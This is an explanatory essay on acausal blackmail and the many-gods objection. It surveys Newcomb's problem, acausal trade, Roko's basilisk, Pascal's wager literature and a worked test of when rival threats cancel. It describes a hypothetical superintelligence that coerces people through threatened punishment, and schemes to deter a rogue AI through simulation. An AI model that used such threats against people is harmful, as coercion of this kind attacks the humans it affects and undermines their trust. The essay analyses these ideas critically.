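# The many-gods objection to acausal blackmail: do rival threats cancel out?

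## What acausal blackmail is and how the objection arose

Acausal blackmail, or acausal extortion, is a threat meant to influence an agent whom the threatener cannot contact. The threatener relies on its own prediction of how the target will choose and on the target's prediction of how the threatener will respond. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum that the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009.

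The many-gods objection to such threats takes its name from the debate over Pascal's wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Critics of the wager answer that many gods are possible and would reward different beliefs. Applied to acausal blackmail, the objection is that many threateners are possible and would make conflicting demands.

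### Expected utility and prior probability

Decision theorists usually rank actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value, or utility, multiplied by its probability. In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, Nick Szabo gives the example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. Its expected value is $1 million, so a person indifferent to risk and delay should put in up to nearly $1 million worth of effort to get that chance. Szabo uses the example to warn against "Pascal's scams", movements or belief systems that ask people to hope for, or worry about, very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. He traces the trouble with such beliefs to the general uncertainty that surrounds them.

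A prior probability is the probability that an agent gives a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account. In everyday matters, the prior soon stops mattering much because evidence accumulates and corrects it. Nobody has observed the threateners in acausal blackmail, so the target's estimate of the threat depends almost entirely on its prior. Suppose that the target would lose 10 units of utility by complying with a demand and 100 million by being punished for refusing. If it puts the chance of punishment at one in a million after refusing and zero after complying, the expected loss from refusing is 100 units, ten times the loss from complying. If it had instead started from one in a hundred million, the expected loss from refusing would be 1 unit and the threat would be worth ignoring, but no experiment can show which of the two probabilities to use.

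### Newcomb's problem

A threat normally works by reaching its target. To explain how prediction might replace that contact, decision theorists use a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A player faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the second. A predictor with a good record has already put the million in the second box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both.

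Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an action by its effects. The player's choice cannot change what is already in the box. Whatever the predictor did, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should judge an action by how good it would be to learn that the agent had taken it. If the predictor is right with probability p, a player who takes one box can expect p × $1,000,000, and a player who takes both can expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. At 90 per cent accuracy, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

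Defenders of updateless decision theory hold that an agent should follow the policy that looks best before it learns which situation it is in. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation of a given kind. A policy of taking one box looks best in advance because the predictor responds to the policy. According to *Acausal Trade*, a page of the LessWrong wiki, causal decision theorists treat the agent's program as though nothing else in the world had shaped it, while on the updateless view other factors influence the program, and the agent's decision is strong evidence about what a similar or well-informed agent will do.

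Evidential and updateless reasoners agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about a case called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 per cent chance of hiding termites that would do $1 million of damage. A reliable predictor who knows whether the termites are there writes to the owner asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, and not both. An owner who gets the letter and pays must therefore have a house without termites, so the evidential reasoner pays, even though paying has no effect on the termites. The updateless reasoner compares policies and refuses. An owner who always pays gets the letter in the 99 per cent of cases without termites and loses $10,990 on average, including termite damage, while an owner who never pays loses $10,000 on average. A commenter under Aram Ebtekar's *Help me understand: how do multiverse acausal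 trades work?* (2025) uses this case against evidential agents. Against causal agents, the commenter uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other but do worse if both betray. The criticism of evidential agents applies only to those who decide after the letter arrives, because one who could bind itself beforehand would also choose not to pay.

### From acausal trade to acausal blackmail

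Acausal trade is an exchange of favours between agents who cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each works out what its partner would want and provides it, and both end up better off. The essay *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes two players of the prisoner's dilemma who can each simulate the other's brain. Each can bargain with the simulation and see that the other will keep the deal, so they can cooperate without trust and without exchanging any information.

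The idea does not require one agent to simulate the other perfectly. According to *Acausal Trade*, an agent might know the other's source code, know that they think alike, or reason only from the fact that the other is a powerful optimiser with certain goals. It does not even need to know that the other exists, as long as it can assign a probability to the other's existence.

The wiki page has a toy example with two agents, one of which values time and the other space. To illustrate the gain with made-up numbers, suppose that each agent has its own universe, which is equally likely to be rich in time or in space. A universe is worth 10 to the agent that values its abundant resource and 1 to the other. An agent that always serves itself expects 5.5. If both agents hand over any universe that suits the other better, each expects 5 from its own universe and 5 from its partner's, for a total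 of 10. The agents never meet, and each gives because it predicts that the other follows the same rule. With many possible partners, an agent would weight its favours by the probability that each partner exists. A target facing many possible threateners has to weight their threats in the same way.

Acausal blackmail puts a punishment where the trade has a favour. For such a threat to work, four things have to hold:

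- The threatener exists, or will exist.
- It models the target well enough to know what the target chooses.
- It makes the punishment depend on that choice, so that refusal brings the punishment and compliance avoids it.
- The target can foresee all this, including what the threatener demands.

The weight of a threat is the probability that the threatener exists, correctly infers the target's choice and carries out the threat. An ordinary blackmailer tells the target that he is making a threat and what he wants. The target of acausal blackmail has to work out both by reasoning alone. The many-gods objection arises because the same reasoning that points to one threatener can point to another with the opposite demand.

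Some people doubt that blackmail and trade are different in kind. In *Extortion and Pascal's wager*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubts that a promise of eternal bliss differs much from a threat of eternal torment, since either would outweigh every other moral consideration. Another asks how anyone gets from "this is acausal extortion" to "reject the deal", given that nobody would take one box in Newcomb's problem when the stakes are gains and both boxes when they are losses. Anyone who accepts that agents can trade by predicting one another needs to explain why they cannot extort one another in the same way, and the many-gods objection is one possible explanation.

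### Roko's post and its reception

On 23 July 2010 Roko Mijic, a LessWrong user who posted as Roko, published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". He imagined an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence that might commit itself to punishing people who had known it could exist but had not worked to create it, because people who foresaw the punishment would work harder. He drew on two of Yudkowsky's ideas: coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that acts on an idealised version of humanity's combined preferences, and timeless decision theory, which is closely related to the updateless view. Anyone who read and understood the argument became a possible target. The scenario later became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with its stare.

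The future system cannot affect what happens in 2010, but what people do then may leave traces that the system can read. Even a causal decision theorist who was certain of the punishment would therefore have reason to avoid it. It is doubtful, however, that the system would carry out the punishment. By the time it could punish anyone, it would already exist and would have nothing left to gain, as Yudkowsky himself argued.

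Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years. Many outsiders took this as proof that he believed the argument. He later said on Reddit, in a comment quoted in Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), that he had been shocked that someone who thought he had found a harmful idea would promptly post it in public. He denied that his outburst meant Roko was right, but he worried that some repaired version of the argument might work. Roko's post had also mentioned a person who had nightmares about the idea.

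Bensinger writes that other LessWrong commenters promptly rejected Roko's argument and that little came of the idea, contrary to the common belief that the site's users accepted it. He also corrects another common belief, that Roko was trying to frighten people into giving money for AI research. Roko argued that an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind would punish people, and that nobody should therefore build one. When a commenter called Gerard objected that such threats were more likely to bring a mob to the gates of Yudkowsky's institute than donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

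Bensinger doesn't count believers and disbelievers, and he concedes that the ban gave users little opportunity to explain their views for years, but his account is better evidence than the press coverage he criticises. A 2014 article in Slate described LessWrong users as "freaked out" without establishing how many, if any, believed the argument. Another prominent user, Gwern, likewise judged that only a few people on the site took it very seriously. Few people seem to have been persuaded, though the idea distressed some who encountered it.

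### How Pascal's wager came in

The ideas behind the objection predate Roko's post. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky dismissed Pascal's original wager by pointing to the "gigantic multiplicity of possible gods", including a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. He added that if every one of these gods offers an infinite reward, it is easy to argue that the rewards cancel. He found it harder to dismiss the case of an AI that calculates probabilities for vast but finite outcomes. Acausal threats usually fall under this harder case, because the threatened punishment can be enormous but still finite, and two finite amounts cancel only if they are equal.

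People had already proposed acausal threats by then, and in the earliest version on record, humans would threaten an AI. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a LessWrong post on whether people could talk a hostile AI out of killing them, traces the idea of influencing an AI through simulations to a message Rolf Nelson sent to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. Under Nelson's plan, which he called AI deterrence, a rogue AI would have to consider the chance that it was in a simulation, whose makers would treat it according to how it treated humanity.

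Nelson's plan prompted the comparison with Pascal. In a LessWrong thread of July 2010, where people were already being cautious about the banned subject, one user asked whether AI deterrence could work. A commenter answered that it was better to think of deterrence as taking part in an acausal economy that spans many universes. He said that to do this well, an agent would need to know its own preferences in far more detail than humans do. For humans, he wrote, the decision problem "deteriorates into a form of Pascal's Wager", one without infinities but with quantities outside the usual range, which are too hard to estimate even though precision still matters.

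The commenter complained that nobody can do the sum, but the many-gods objection requires that the sum come out at zero, or at least favour no particular demand. Other users came closer to it. Some answered Roko by inventing a counter-threatener, meaning a possible agent that would punish those who met another threatener's demand. In their version, this was a superintelligence bent on preventing the basilisk. Another commenter, who doubted all acausal deals, argued that in a multiverse containing all possibilities, any partner who responds to a choice in one way has near-copies who respond in every other way, so the deal is an illusion. By August 2022 the religious label was in use, in a question by Aditya Malik titled "Many Gods refutation and Instrumental Goals", which is indexed under *Acausal Trade*.

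RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, described the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, an argument for giving money or allegiance. Bensinger objects that nobody ever cites a case of someone using it that way. He is right that this was not Roko's purpose, but the two arguments are still alike, because both weigh a small, certain sacrifice against an enormous, improbable loss and single out one powerful being from all those that might exist.

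According to the many-gods objection, for any possible threatener that would punish a person for refusing its demand, there is another possible threatener that would punish the same person for meeting it. The mere possibility of a threat therefore gives that person no reason to obey.

Do the threats really cancel? And if they do, what follows for the person they are aimed at?

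## The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician and philosopher, set out his wager in the *Pensées*, an unfinished collection of notes. He thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and that a person should therefore consider what there is to gain or lose by believing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* explains, other writers had made similar arguments before him, but Pascal's was distinctive because he reasoned explicitly in terms of probabilities and payoffs.

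### Pascal's decision table

Philosophers now usually present the wager as a table with a row for each option and a column for each way the world might be. Wagering for God means living in a way that fosters belief, since people may not be able to believe something just by deciding to. If God exists, a person who wagers for him gains salvation, which has infinite utility. The other outcomes have finite utilities, f1, f2 and f3, whose exact values do not matter.

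| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

If a person gives God's existence the probability p, the expected utilities are:

- Wager for God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1 = ∞
- Wager against God: p × f2 + (1 − p) × f3, which is finite

Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinity, and adding or subtracting a finite amount makes no difference. Someone who thinks God has a one in a trillion chance of existing therefore gets the same infinite expected utility from wagering as someone who thinks the chance is one in two. Pascal only had to persuade doubters that the probability of God's existence was above zero.

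### Adding a rival god

Now suppose that there might instead be a rival god who gives an infinite reward only to people who reject Pascal's God.

| | Pascal's God exists | The rival god exists | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for Pascal's God | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Reject Pascal's God | finite | ∞ | finite |

If the rival has probability q, wagering for Pascal's God has an expected utility of p × ∞ plus a finite amount, and rejecting him has an expected utility of q × ∞ plus a finite amount. Both are infinite and neither is higher, even if p is one in ten and q is one in a trillion, so expected utility gives no reason to prefer either option. Pascal's argument succeeded because the size of the probability did not matter, but for the same reason there is an equally good argument for rejecting his God.

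Alan Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) shows that a similar tie arises even without a rival god. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads, which philosophers call a mixed strategy. The expected utility is half of infinity plus half of a finite amount, which is still infinite. Rolling a die and wagering only on a six is just as good. So is going for a beer, because the drinker might end up wagering for God anyway. Every option with any chance of an infinite reward has the same infinite expected utility, and Hájek argues that everything a person might do has such a chance.

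Infinite punishments cause a further problem because they can make expected utilities undefined. "Salvaging Pascal's Wager" (Jackson and Rogers, 2019) gives a table in which Christianity and Islam each promise an infinite reward to their own believers and an infinite punishment to everyone else. Believing in either religion then has an expected utility of infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Atheism has an expected utility of minus infinity, so it looks like a bad choice. But Jackson and Rogers add a possibility that Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober raised in "Betting Against Pascal's Wager" (1994): undiscovered laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. With this possibility included, all three options have undefined expected utilities. The table resembles acausal blackmail more closely than Pascal's does, because it includes punishments,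 which a threatener relies on.

### From Diderot's imam to Cargile's gods

Hájek credits the many-gods objection to the eighteenth-century French philosopher Denis Diderot, who remarked that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal. Jackson and Rogers note that the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali had already proposed a version of the wager before Pascal.

Diderot's objection needed only one rival religion, and the one he chose had millions of followers. In his 1966 paper "Pascal's Wager", James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more gods. For any real number x, there might be a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. Nobody worships such gods, but infinitely many of them are logically possible.

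Jeff Jordan, a defender of the wager, has suggested that a person might still have to believe in some god, even if it is unclear which. If only gods offer infinite rewards, and only to believers, an atheist has no chance of an infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* gives two answers to Jordan. An infinite reward might come from something other than a god, such as a machine that gives supreme pleasure to people whatever they believe. Or there might be a god who punishes people who wager for him and rewards people who don't, like the "perverse master" that Michael Martin described in 1983. Either possibility gives atheists some chance of an infinite reward, which is enough to restore the tie.

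### Choosing the most probable god

In 1994 George Schlesinger proposed a rule for breaking such ties. When two options offer different chances of the same prize, a person should take the better chance, even if the prize is infinite. Hardly anyone would hesitate to choose a 99.9999 per cent chance of heaven over a 0.0001 per cent chance. By this rule, wagering for God is better than the coin toss, which gives a lower chance of salvation. If several gods offer equal rewards, a person should wager for the one most likely to exist.

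Hájek finds Schlesinger's rule plausible at first sight but points out that Pascal never used it, so the wager as Pascal wrote it is still invalid. This criticism of Pascal is fair, but it matters little to someone who only wants to know which god to choose. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, raises a more serious difficulty. Under expected utility theory, a person should be indifferent between two options with the same expected utility, but under Schlesinger's rule they should prefer one of them. Bartha thinks the rule is right but looks ad hoc unless it follows from a systematic account of preferences.

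*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) bases the rule on stochastic dominance instead. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose one option gives a 10 per cent chance of an infinite reward, another gives a 1 per cent chance, and both otherwise give a payoff of 10. Both have infinite expected utility, but the first stochastically dominates the second.

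Stochastic dominance gives less guidance when the option with the better chance of an infinite reward otherwise gives a smaller reward. Suppose a person can choose between a certain reward of 10 and a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of an infinite reward and a 99 per cent chance of 9. The gamble gives a better chance of the infinite reward, but the certain option gives a better chance of getting at least 10, so neither dominates and the person may choose either. Religions make different demands on their followers. If the most probable god is also the most demanding, stochastic dominance alone does not require anyone to choose that god.

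### Comparing infinite rewards by ratio

Bartha's own solution is to replace utilities with relative utilities, which compare how good two outcomes are relative to a base point, an outcome at least as bad as any other in the table. One outcome is infinitely better than another if a person would give up the lesser one for any chance of the greater one, however small, even if losing the gamble would leave them at the base point. Bartha derives relative utilities from a person's preferences between gambles, so he does not have to treat infinity as an ordinary amount of utility.

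He then tells people to maximise their expected utility relative to the best outcome, which is salvation. Salvation has a value of 1 relative to itself, and every earthly outcome has a value of 0, because any finite good is a negligible fraction of an infinite one. The expected relative utility of wagering for a god is therefore the probability that the god exists. Suppose, for illustration, that god A has a 3 per cent chance of existing and god B has a 1 per cent chance, and that each offers the same reward, but only to its own followers.

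| | A exists | B exists | No god exists | Expected relative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Wager for B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wager against both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering for A is best. If the two gods were equally probable, a person could choose either, but wagering against both would still be worse.

The method also works when each god damns everyone who wagers for the other or for neither. Damnation becomes the base point, and an ordinary finite life is already infinitely good compared with it. Bartha suggests that nobody would risk hell to exchange such a life for heaven, so he gives both heaven and an ordinary life a value of 1. The expected relative utility of each option is then the probability of avoiding damnation, which is 0.99 for wagering for A, 0.97 for wagering for B and 0.96 for wagering against both. The sum no longer contains infinity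 minus infinity, and the person tries to make damnation as unlikely as possible.

Bartha's method does not guarantee that wagering for some god is best. He discusses another form of Mougin and Sober's suggestion, which they call "X-theology", on which atheists go to heaven and theists go to hell whether or not God exists. Bartha accepts that someone who finds X-theology probable enough should be an atheist, but he denies that this is a problem for defenders of the wager, because people who assign different probabilities should still wager for God.

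This answer gives up much of the wager's appeal. Pascal's argument was supposed to work for anyone who gave God a positive probability. Bartha acknowledges that it did so only by assuming that every other source of infinite reward had zero probability, an assumption he calls "both unjustified and implausible". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* similarly describes the objection as charging that the wager begs the question.

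Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio reach a similar conclusion in *Surreal Decisions* (2021). They use surreal numbers, a system that the mathematician John Conway devised, in which infinite numbers come in different sizes. If salvation is worth the infinite number ω, a half chance of it is worth ω/2 and a one-in-six chance is worth ω/6. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is therefore worse than wagering outright, and this solves Hájek's problem of mixed strategies. But with many gods, Chen and Rubio conclude, the right bet depends on how probable a person thinks each god is. The wager therefore cannot replace an argument about which god, if any, exists.

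Probability might not settle the matter if some gods offer more than others. Bartha imagines two gods who both offer endless life, Argle with finite happiness at every moment and Bargle with infinite happiness. If Bargle's heaven is infinitely better than Argle's, a person should wager for Bargle no matter how improbable he is. Bartha would still choose the more probable god. He thinks few people would give up a certain eternity of ordinary happiness for a tiny chance of Bargle's heaven and an almost certain return to a finite life. He does not claim to prove this, and he allows that someone with different preferences could reasonably choose Bargle. Anyone could then change that person's wager by inventing a god with a sufficiently generous heaven.

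Jackson and Rogers also use ratios, but more simply. They assume that nobody can experience infinite pleasure in a single moment, so an infinite reward is a finite amount of happiness per day that goes on forever. To compare two such rewards, they multiply each daily amount by its probability, add up the results over longer and longer periods, and find the ratio that the totals approach. An eternity at 100 units a day is a hundred times as good as an eternity at 1 unit a day.

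The main example is a fictional man called Peter, who is choosing between eight worldviews. He gives atheism a probability of 0.5, and it has the highest expected value over the first 100 years. After 10,000 years it has the second lowest, and in the long run the finite worldviews don't affect the ranking. Peter should then choose Islam, even though he gives it a probability of only 0.03, the same as Mormonism and Hinduism. Each of the three would give him 10 units a day if he chose it and it were true, but the penalty for wrongly rejecting Islam is 20 units a day, twice that for Mormonism or Hinduism. Choosing Islam therefore improves his expected outcome by 0.03 × (10 + 20), or 0.9 units a day, compared with 0.03 × (10 + 10), or 0.6, for each of the other two. Christianity has the same reward and penalty as Islam, but Peter gives it a probability of only 0.01, so choosing it improves his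 expected outcome by 0.3.

The example shows that severe punishments can favour a religion even when it is no more probable than its rivals. Jackson and Rogers recognise that if there were no limit to the happiness a person could feel in a finite time, some worldview could promise so much that it would have the highest expected value at almost any probability. Ruling out infinite pleasure in a single moment does not remove this danger, because a finite amount can still be arbitrarily large.

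### Invented gods and living traditions

Some defenders of the wager argue that only religions with a living tradition deserve consideration, which excludes invented gods like Cargile's. An invented god may well be much less probable than one that people have worshipped for centuries, but in Pascal's original table even a one in a trillion chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected utility. A person can therefore ignore the invented god only if its probability is exactly zero. Many philosophers think that a rational person should give zero probability only to contradictions, and Hájek points out that Pascal ought to welcome this principle, because it supports his claim that God's probability is above zero.

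Even if it were acceptable to ignore invented gods, Diderot's imam would still pose a problem, because Islam is a living tradition just as Christianity is. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* finds that defenders who dismissed exotic religions had not justified doing so. It then offers its own justification, which is that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring every religion but one when they face the wager. On this argument, a Jewish Pascal, a Christian Pascal and a Muslim Pascal would each consider a different religion. The argument may excuse each of them for considering only one option, but it does not help someone who is already considering several.

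Jackson and Rogers let people give each worldview whatever probability they think it deserves, rather than relying on tradition. When critics object that there are infinitely many possible gods, they reply that every decision involves infinitely many possibilities, and that nobody could use decision theory without leaving most of them out. They see no reason to treat religion differently.

This reply works only if people already use a method such as weighting gods by probability. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore bizarre possibilities because a tiny probability multiplied by an ordinary loss is a tiny expected loss. Under Pascal's arithmetic, where the stakes are infinite, omitting a single god could change the result. If people weight gods by probability, they can safely leave out improbable ones that offer no more than the others, unless so many are on one side that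 their combined probability matters.

Hájek considers a person who thinks infinitely many gods are equally probable. Each god would then have an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If salvation has an infinite value ω and the probability of a given god is 1/ω, the expected value of that god's reward is 1, and the finite disadvantages of wagering could outweigh it. Bartha's method does not allow infinitesimal probabilities. Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, objects that Bartha has no right to exclude them if they are as respectable as infinite utilities. Oppy also argues that Bartha overlooks other gods that deserve as much consideration, including a "jealous cartel" of gods that would be as good a bet as a single jealous god.

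### From infinite rewards to finite threats

Hájek also considers a version of the wager in which salvation has a finite value, just large enough to persuade the most sceptical person who still gives God some ordinary positive probability. Wagering for God then has a higher expected utility than tossing a coin, so the tie does not arise. A rival god who offers a finite reward no longer has the same effect either, because the offer adds only that reward multiplied by the rival's probability to the expected utility of rejecting Pascal's God.

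The same is true of finite threats. The target in the earlier example would lose 10 units by complying and has a one in a million chance of losing 100 million by refusing, an expected loss of 100 units. Adding a counter-threatener that has a one in a billion chance of punishing the target just as severely for complying raises the expected loss from complying from 10 units to 10.1, still far less than 100. If both punishments were infinite, both expected losses would be infinite and the target could not compare them. With finite punishments, a counter-threatener this improbable can change the decision only by threatening a much larger loss. If its punishment were a thousand times as severe, the expected loss from complying would be 110 units, and the target would do better to refuse.

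## When rival threats cancel

Malik stated the objection in two sentences in August 2022. He wrote that there are too many possible AIs to care about any particular one, and that if a person makes an acausal deal with one of them, another might punish that person for not following it. One reader asked whether anyone had written the refutation down rigorously, and another told Malik to make his premises and inferential steps explicit.

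In a LessWrong discussion of January 2026, a commenter gave a more concrete example. Suppose two AIs hate each other and both want to exist. AI A would punish people who did not help create it, but AI B would punish people who helped A. The commenter concluded that threatening humans is pointless, because they have no idea what an extorter would want them to do.

### The objection in premises

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

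1. A possible threatener gives the target a reason to comply only if the target expects to lose more by refusing.
2. For every possible threatener that would punish the target for refusing a demand, there is a possible counter-threatener that would punish the target for meeting it.
3. The threat and the counter-threat are equally serious, meaning that the weight of each multiplied by the loss it threatens comes to the same amount.
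4. Therefore, the target expects to lose as much from punishment if it complies as if it refuses.
5. Complying also has a cost of its own.
6. Therefore, the target does better to refuse.

Premise 2 is easy to accept because it concerns only what is possible, and anyone can describe a counter-threatener by reversing a threatener's demand. Premise 3 is much stronger, and neither Malik nor the commenter with the two AIs argues for it. Even if A and B hate each other equally, B may be less likely to exist than A, or less able to punish anyone.

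The objection can still work with a weaker premise 3. Complying in itself leaves the target worse off, so the counter-threat can be slightly less serious than the threat and the target will still do better to refuse. How much less serious it can be depends on how much the target loses by complying.

### A test for complying

The target can test whether to comply by comparing expected utilities, with punishments counted as losses. For each possible agent i, let:

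- rᵢ be the probability that the agent exists and punishes the target if the target refuses the demand
- sᵢ be the probability that the agent exists and punishes the target if the target complies
- Lᵢ be the loss that the punishment would cause

Let c be the cost of complying. Using Σ for the sum over all possible agents, the expected losses are:

- Refuse: Σ rᵢLᵢ
- Comply: c + Σ sᵢLᵢ

Complying is better only if Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)Lᵢ > c.

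For a threatener, r is higher than s, and for a counter-threatener the reverse is true. If an agent is equally likely to punish the target whether or not it complies, r equals s and the agent drops out of the sum, no matter how probable it is or how severe its punishment. Rewards count as negative losses, so rewarding refusal has the same effect as punishing compliance.

Four entities invented by another commenter in the January 2026 discussion show how the test works. Entity A punishes people who tried to prevent its creation. Entity B punishes people who did not try to prevent A's creation. Entity C punishes people who wasted time thinking about such things, and entity D rewards the same people with coupons for unlimited free ice cream. The commenter asked why anyone should fear A more than the others.

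B is a counter-threatener for a person deciding whether to try to stop A, because anyone who obeys A disobeys B. C and D make no difference to the decision, because the person has already spent time thinking about the matter and cannot undo it. Inventing more entities like C and D does not bring the sum any closer to zero.

A threatener that makes mistakes partly offsets its own threat. Suppose it has a one in a million chance of existing, always punishes people it believes have refused, and judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. Then r is 0.9 in a million and s is 0.1 in a million, so complying reduces the chance of punishment by only 0.8 in a million. If it judged correctly only half the time, r and s would be equal and the target would have no reason to comply. For simplicity, the threateners in the examples below never punish anyone who complies.

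Because only the difference between r and s matters, a person can be quite afraid of punishment and still have no reason to comply. In January 2026, a commenter urged the person who started the discussion to estimate the chance of punishment for each of the two actions under consideration. That person replied that the difference was almost certainly more than 1 in 1,000. The commenter guessed about 1 in 10 billion, give or take two orders of magnitude.

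If the target would lose a billion units from the punishment and 10 from complying, the break-even difference in probability is 1 in 100 million. With a difference of 1 in 1,000, complying would reduce the expected punishment by a million units and be well worth it, but with a difference of 1 in 10 billion, it would save only a tenth of a unit, so it would not be. At the top of the commenter's range, the target would be indifferent between complying and refusing.

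### How close the balance must be

Suppose a single threatener has a weight of one in a million and threatens a loss of a billion units, while complying means losing 10 units. Refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 units, so the target should comply.

Suppose a counter-threatener threatens the same loss for complying. Refusing becomes as good as complying only if this threat adds at least 990 units to the expected loss from complying. The counter-threatener's weight must therefore be at least 0.99 in a million, or 99 per cent of the threatener's. At 98 per cent, the total expected loss from complying is 990 units, and the target should still comply.

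If both agents threaten the same loss L, the threatener has weight r, and the cost of complying is c, the counter-threatener's weight must be at least 1 − c/(rL) times the threatener's. This fraction rises as L grows. The table keeps r at one in a million and c at 10.

| Threatened loss | Expected loss from refusing | Counter-threatener's weight needed, as a share of the threatener's |
|---|---|---|
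| 100 million | 100 | 90% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 99.999% |

Rough balance is therefore not enough for rival threats to cancel when the threatened loss is large. Suppose the counter-threat has 90 per cent of the weight of the threat, which someone might reasonably call about equal, and the threatened loss is a trillion units in each case. The expected loss is 1,000,000 units from refusing and 900,010 from complying, a difference of almost 100,000 in favour of complying. If the counter-threat instead has slightly more weight than the threat, the target has a stronger reason to refuse than if neither existed.

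The counter-threat can come from several agents. Ninety-nine counter-threateners, each with 1 per cent of the threatener's weight, would offset the threat as much as one with 99 per cent. But if there are many weak counter-threateners, there may also be many weak threateners making the original demand, so the target has to add up the weights on both sides.

Yudkowsky made the same point about rough balance in *Pascal's Mugging*. He imagined a stranger who demands $5 and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people. He wrote that unless the probabilities on the two sides cancelled exactly, tiny differences between them would dominate the decision of an AI that maximised expected utility.

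Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about whether the probabilities would cancel. One argued that refusing to pay was no more likely to cause the deaths than paying. Typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause terrible suffering in some world outside our own, he said, but it might just as easily prevent it, so nobody refrains from typing them. Another commenter agreed about the typing but not about the mugger, because the mugger's words are at least slight evidence that he will do what he says. According to a further reply, even the probabilities in the typing example might not cancel exactly, because causing suffering and preventing it are different hypotheses, and a program with no bias toward cancellation might calculate slightly different probabilities for them.

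The target of acausal blackmail never hears from a mugger, so its position is closer to that of the person typing. It has no testimony favoring one threat over another, although it may have other reasons to give one more weight. Without such reasons, it might treat opposite threats as equally probable, but that would be an assumption. The complexity-based prior that Yudkowsky discusses would not guarantee equality either, because it halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. A counter-threatener that took one more bit to describe than the threatener would be half as probable.

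The same problem affects a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's later version of the mugging. In this version, a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal gives this a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, so he expects to gain 100 happy days by handing over a wallet worth one happy day. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, report Hiller and Hansen's suggestion that for each mugger there is a symmetric mugger who would offer a similar reward for keeping the wallet.

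If the two rewards are the same size, Pascal should keep his wallet only if the symmetric mugger's offer is at least 99 per cent as probable as the original one. Hiller and Hansen's response has the advantage of working within ordinary decision theory without requiring Pascal to ignore small probabilities. But it needs the symmetry to be almost perfect, and imagining a symmetric mugger does not show that it is.

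### Rival demands

People who raise the many-gods objection often emphasise that a person cannot obey everyone. In January 2026 a commenter wrote that each of us is being "acausally-mugged in every direction, all at once", and that nobody could meet every possible mugger's demands. This is true, but a person could still have a reason to meet one of the demands.

Suppose there are ten possible threateners, each with a weight of one in a million. Each threatens a loss of a billion units unless the target meets its demand, and meeting a demand means losing 10 units. The demands are incompatible, so the target can meet only one.

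- Refuse all ten: 10 × 1,000 = 10,000
- Obey one: 10 + 9 × 1,000 = 9,010

Obeying one threatener is better than refusing all ten by 990 units, the same advantage it would have if the other nine did not exist. Those nine would punish the target whether it refused everyone or obeyed a rival, so for each of them r equals s and they do not affect the comparison. With a million such threateners, the expected losses would be far higher, but obeying one would still be better by 990 units.

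The calculation assumes that punishments add up if more than one threatener exists. If punishment by several were no worse than punishment by one, and the threateners existed independently of each other, the expected loss from refusing all ten would fall by less than a tenth of a unit.

Incompatibility does reduce how much loss the target can avoid. If the ten demands were compatible, the target could give up 100 to meet them all and avoid the whole expected loss of 10,000. Because they are incompatible, it can avoid only a tenth of that loss. The target has no reason to prefer any one demand to the others, but it does have a reason to pick one rather than refuse them all. Bartha similarly concluded that a person facing two equally probable gods should wager for one of them rather than neither.

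Malik's wording describes rivals of this kind. An AI that would punish a person "for not following it" would do so whether the person followed a competitor or no AI at all. Adding such AIs gives the person more to fear but doesn't cancel the reason to obey one of them. Later in the exchange, Malik described an AI that would punish people for following the original basilisk. That AI could be a counter-threatener, provided it would spare people who refused both.

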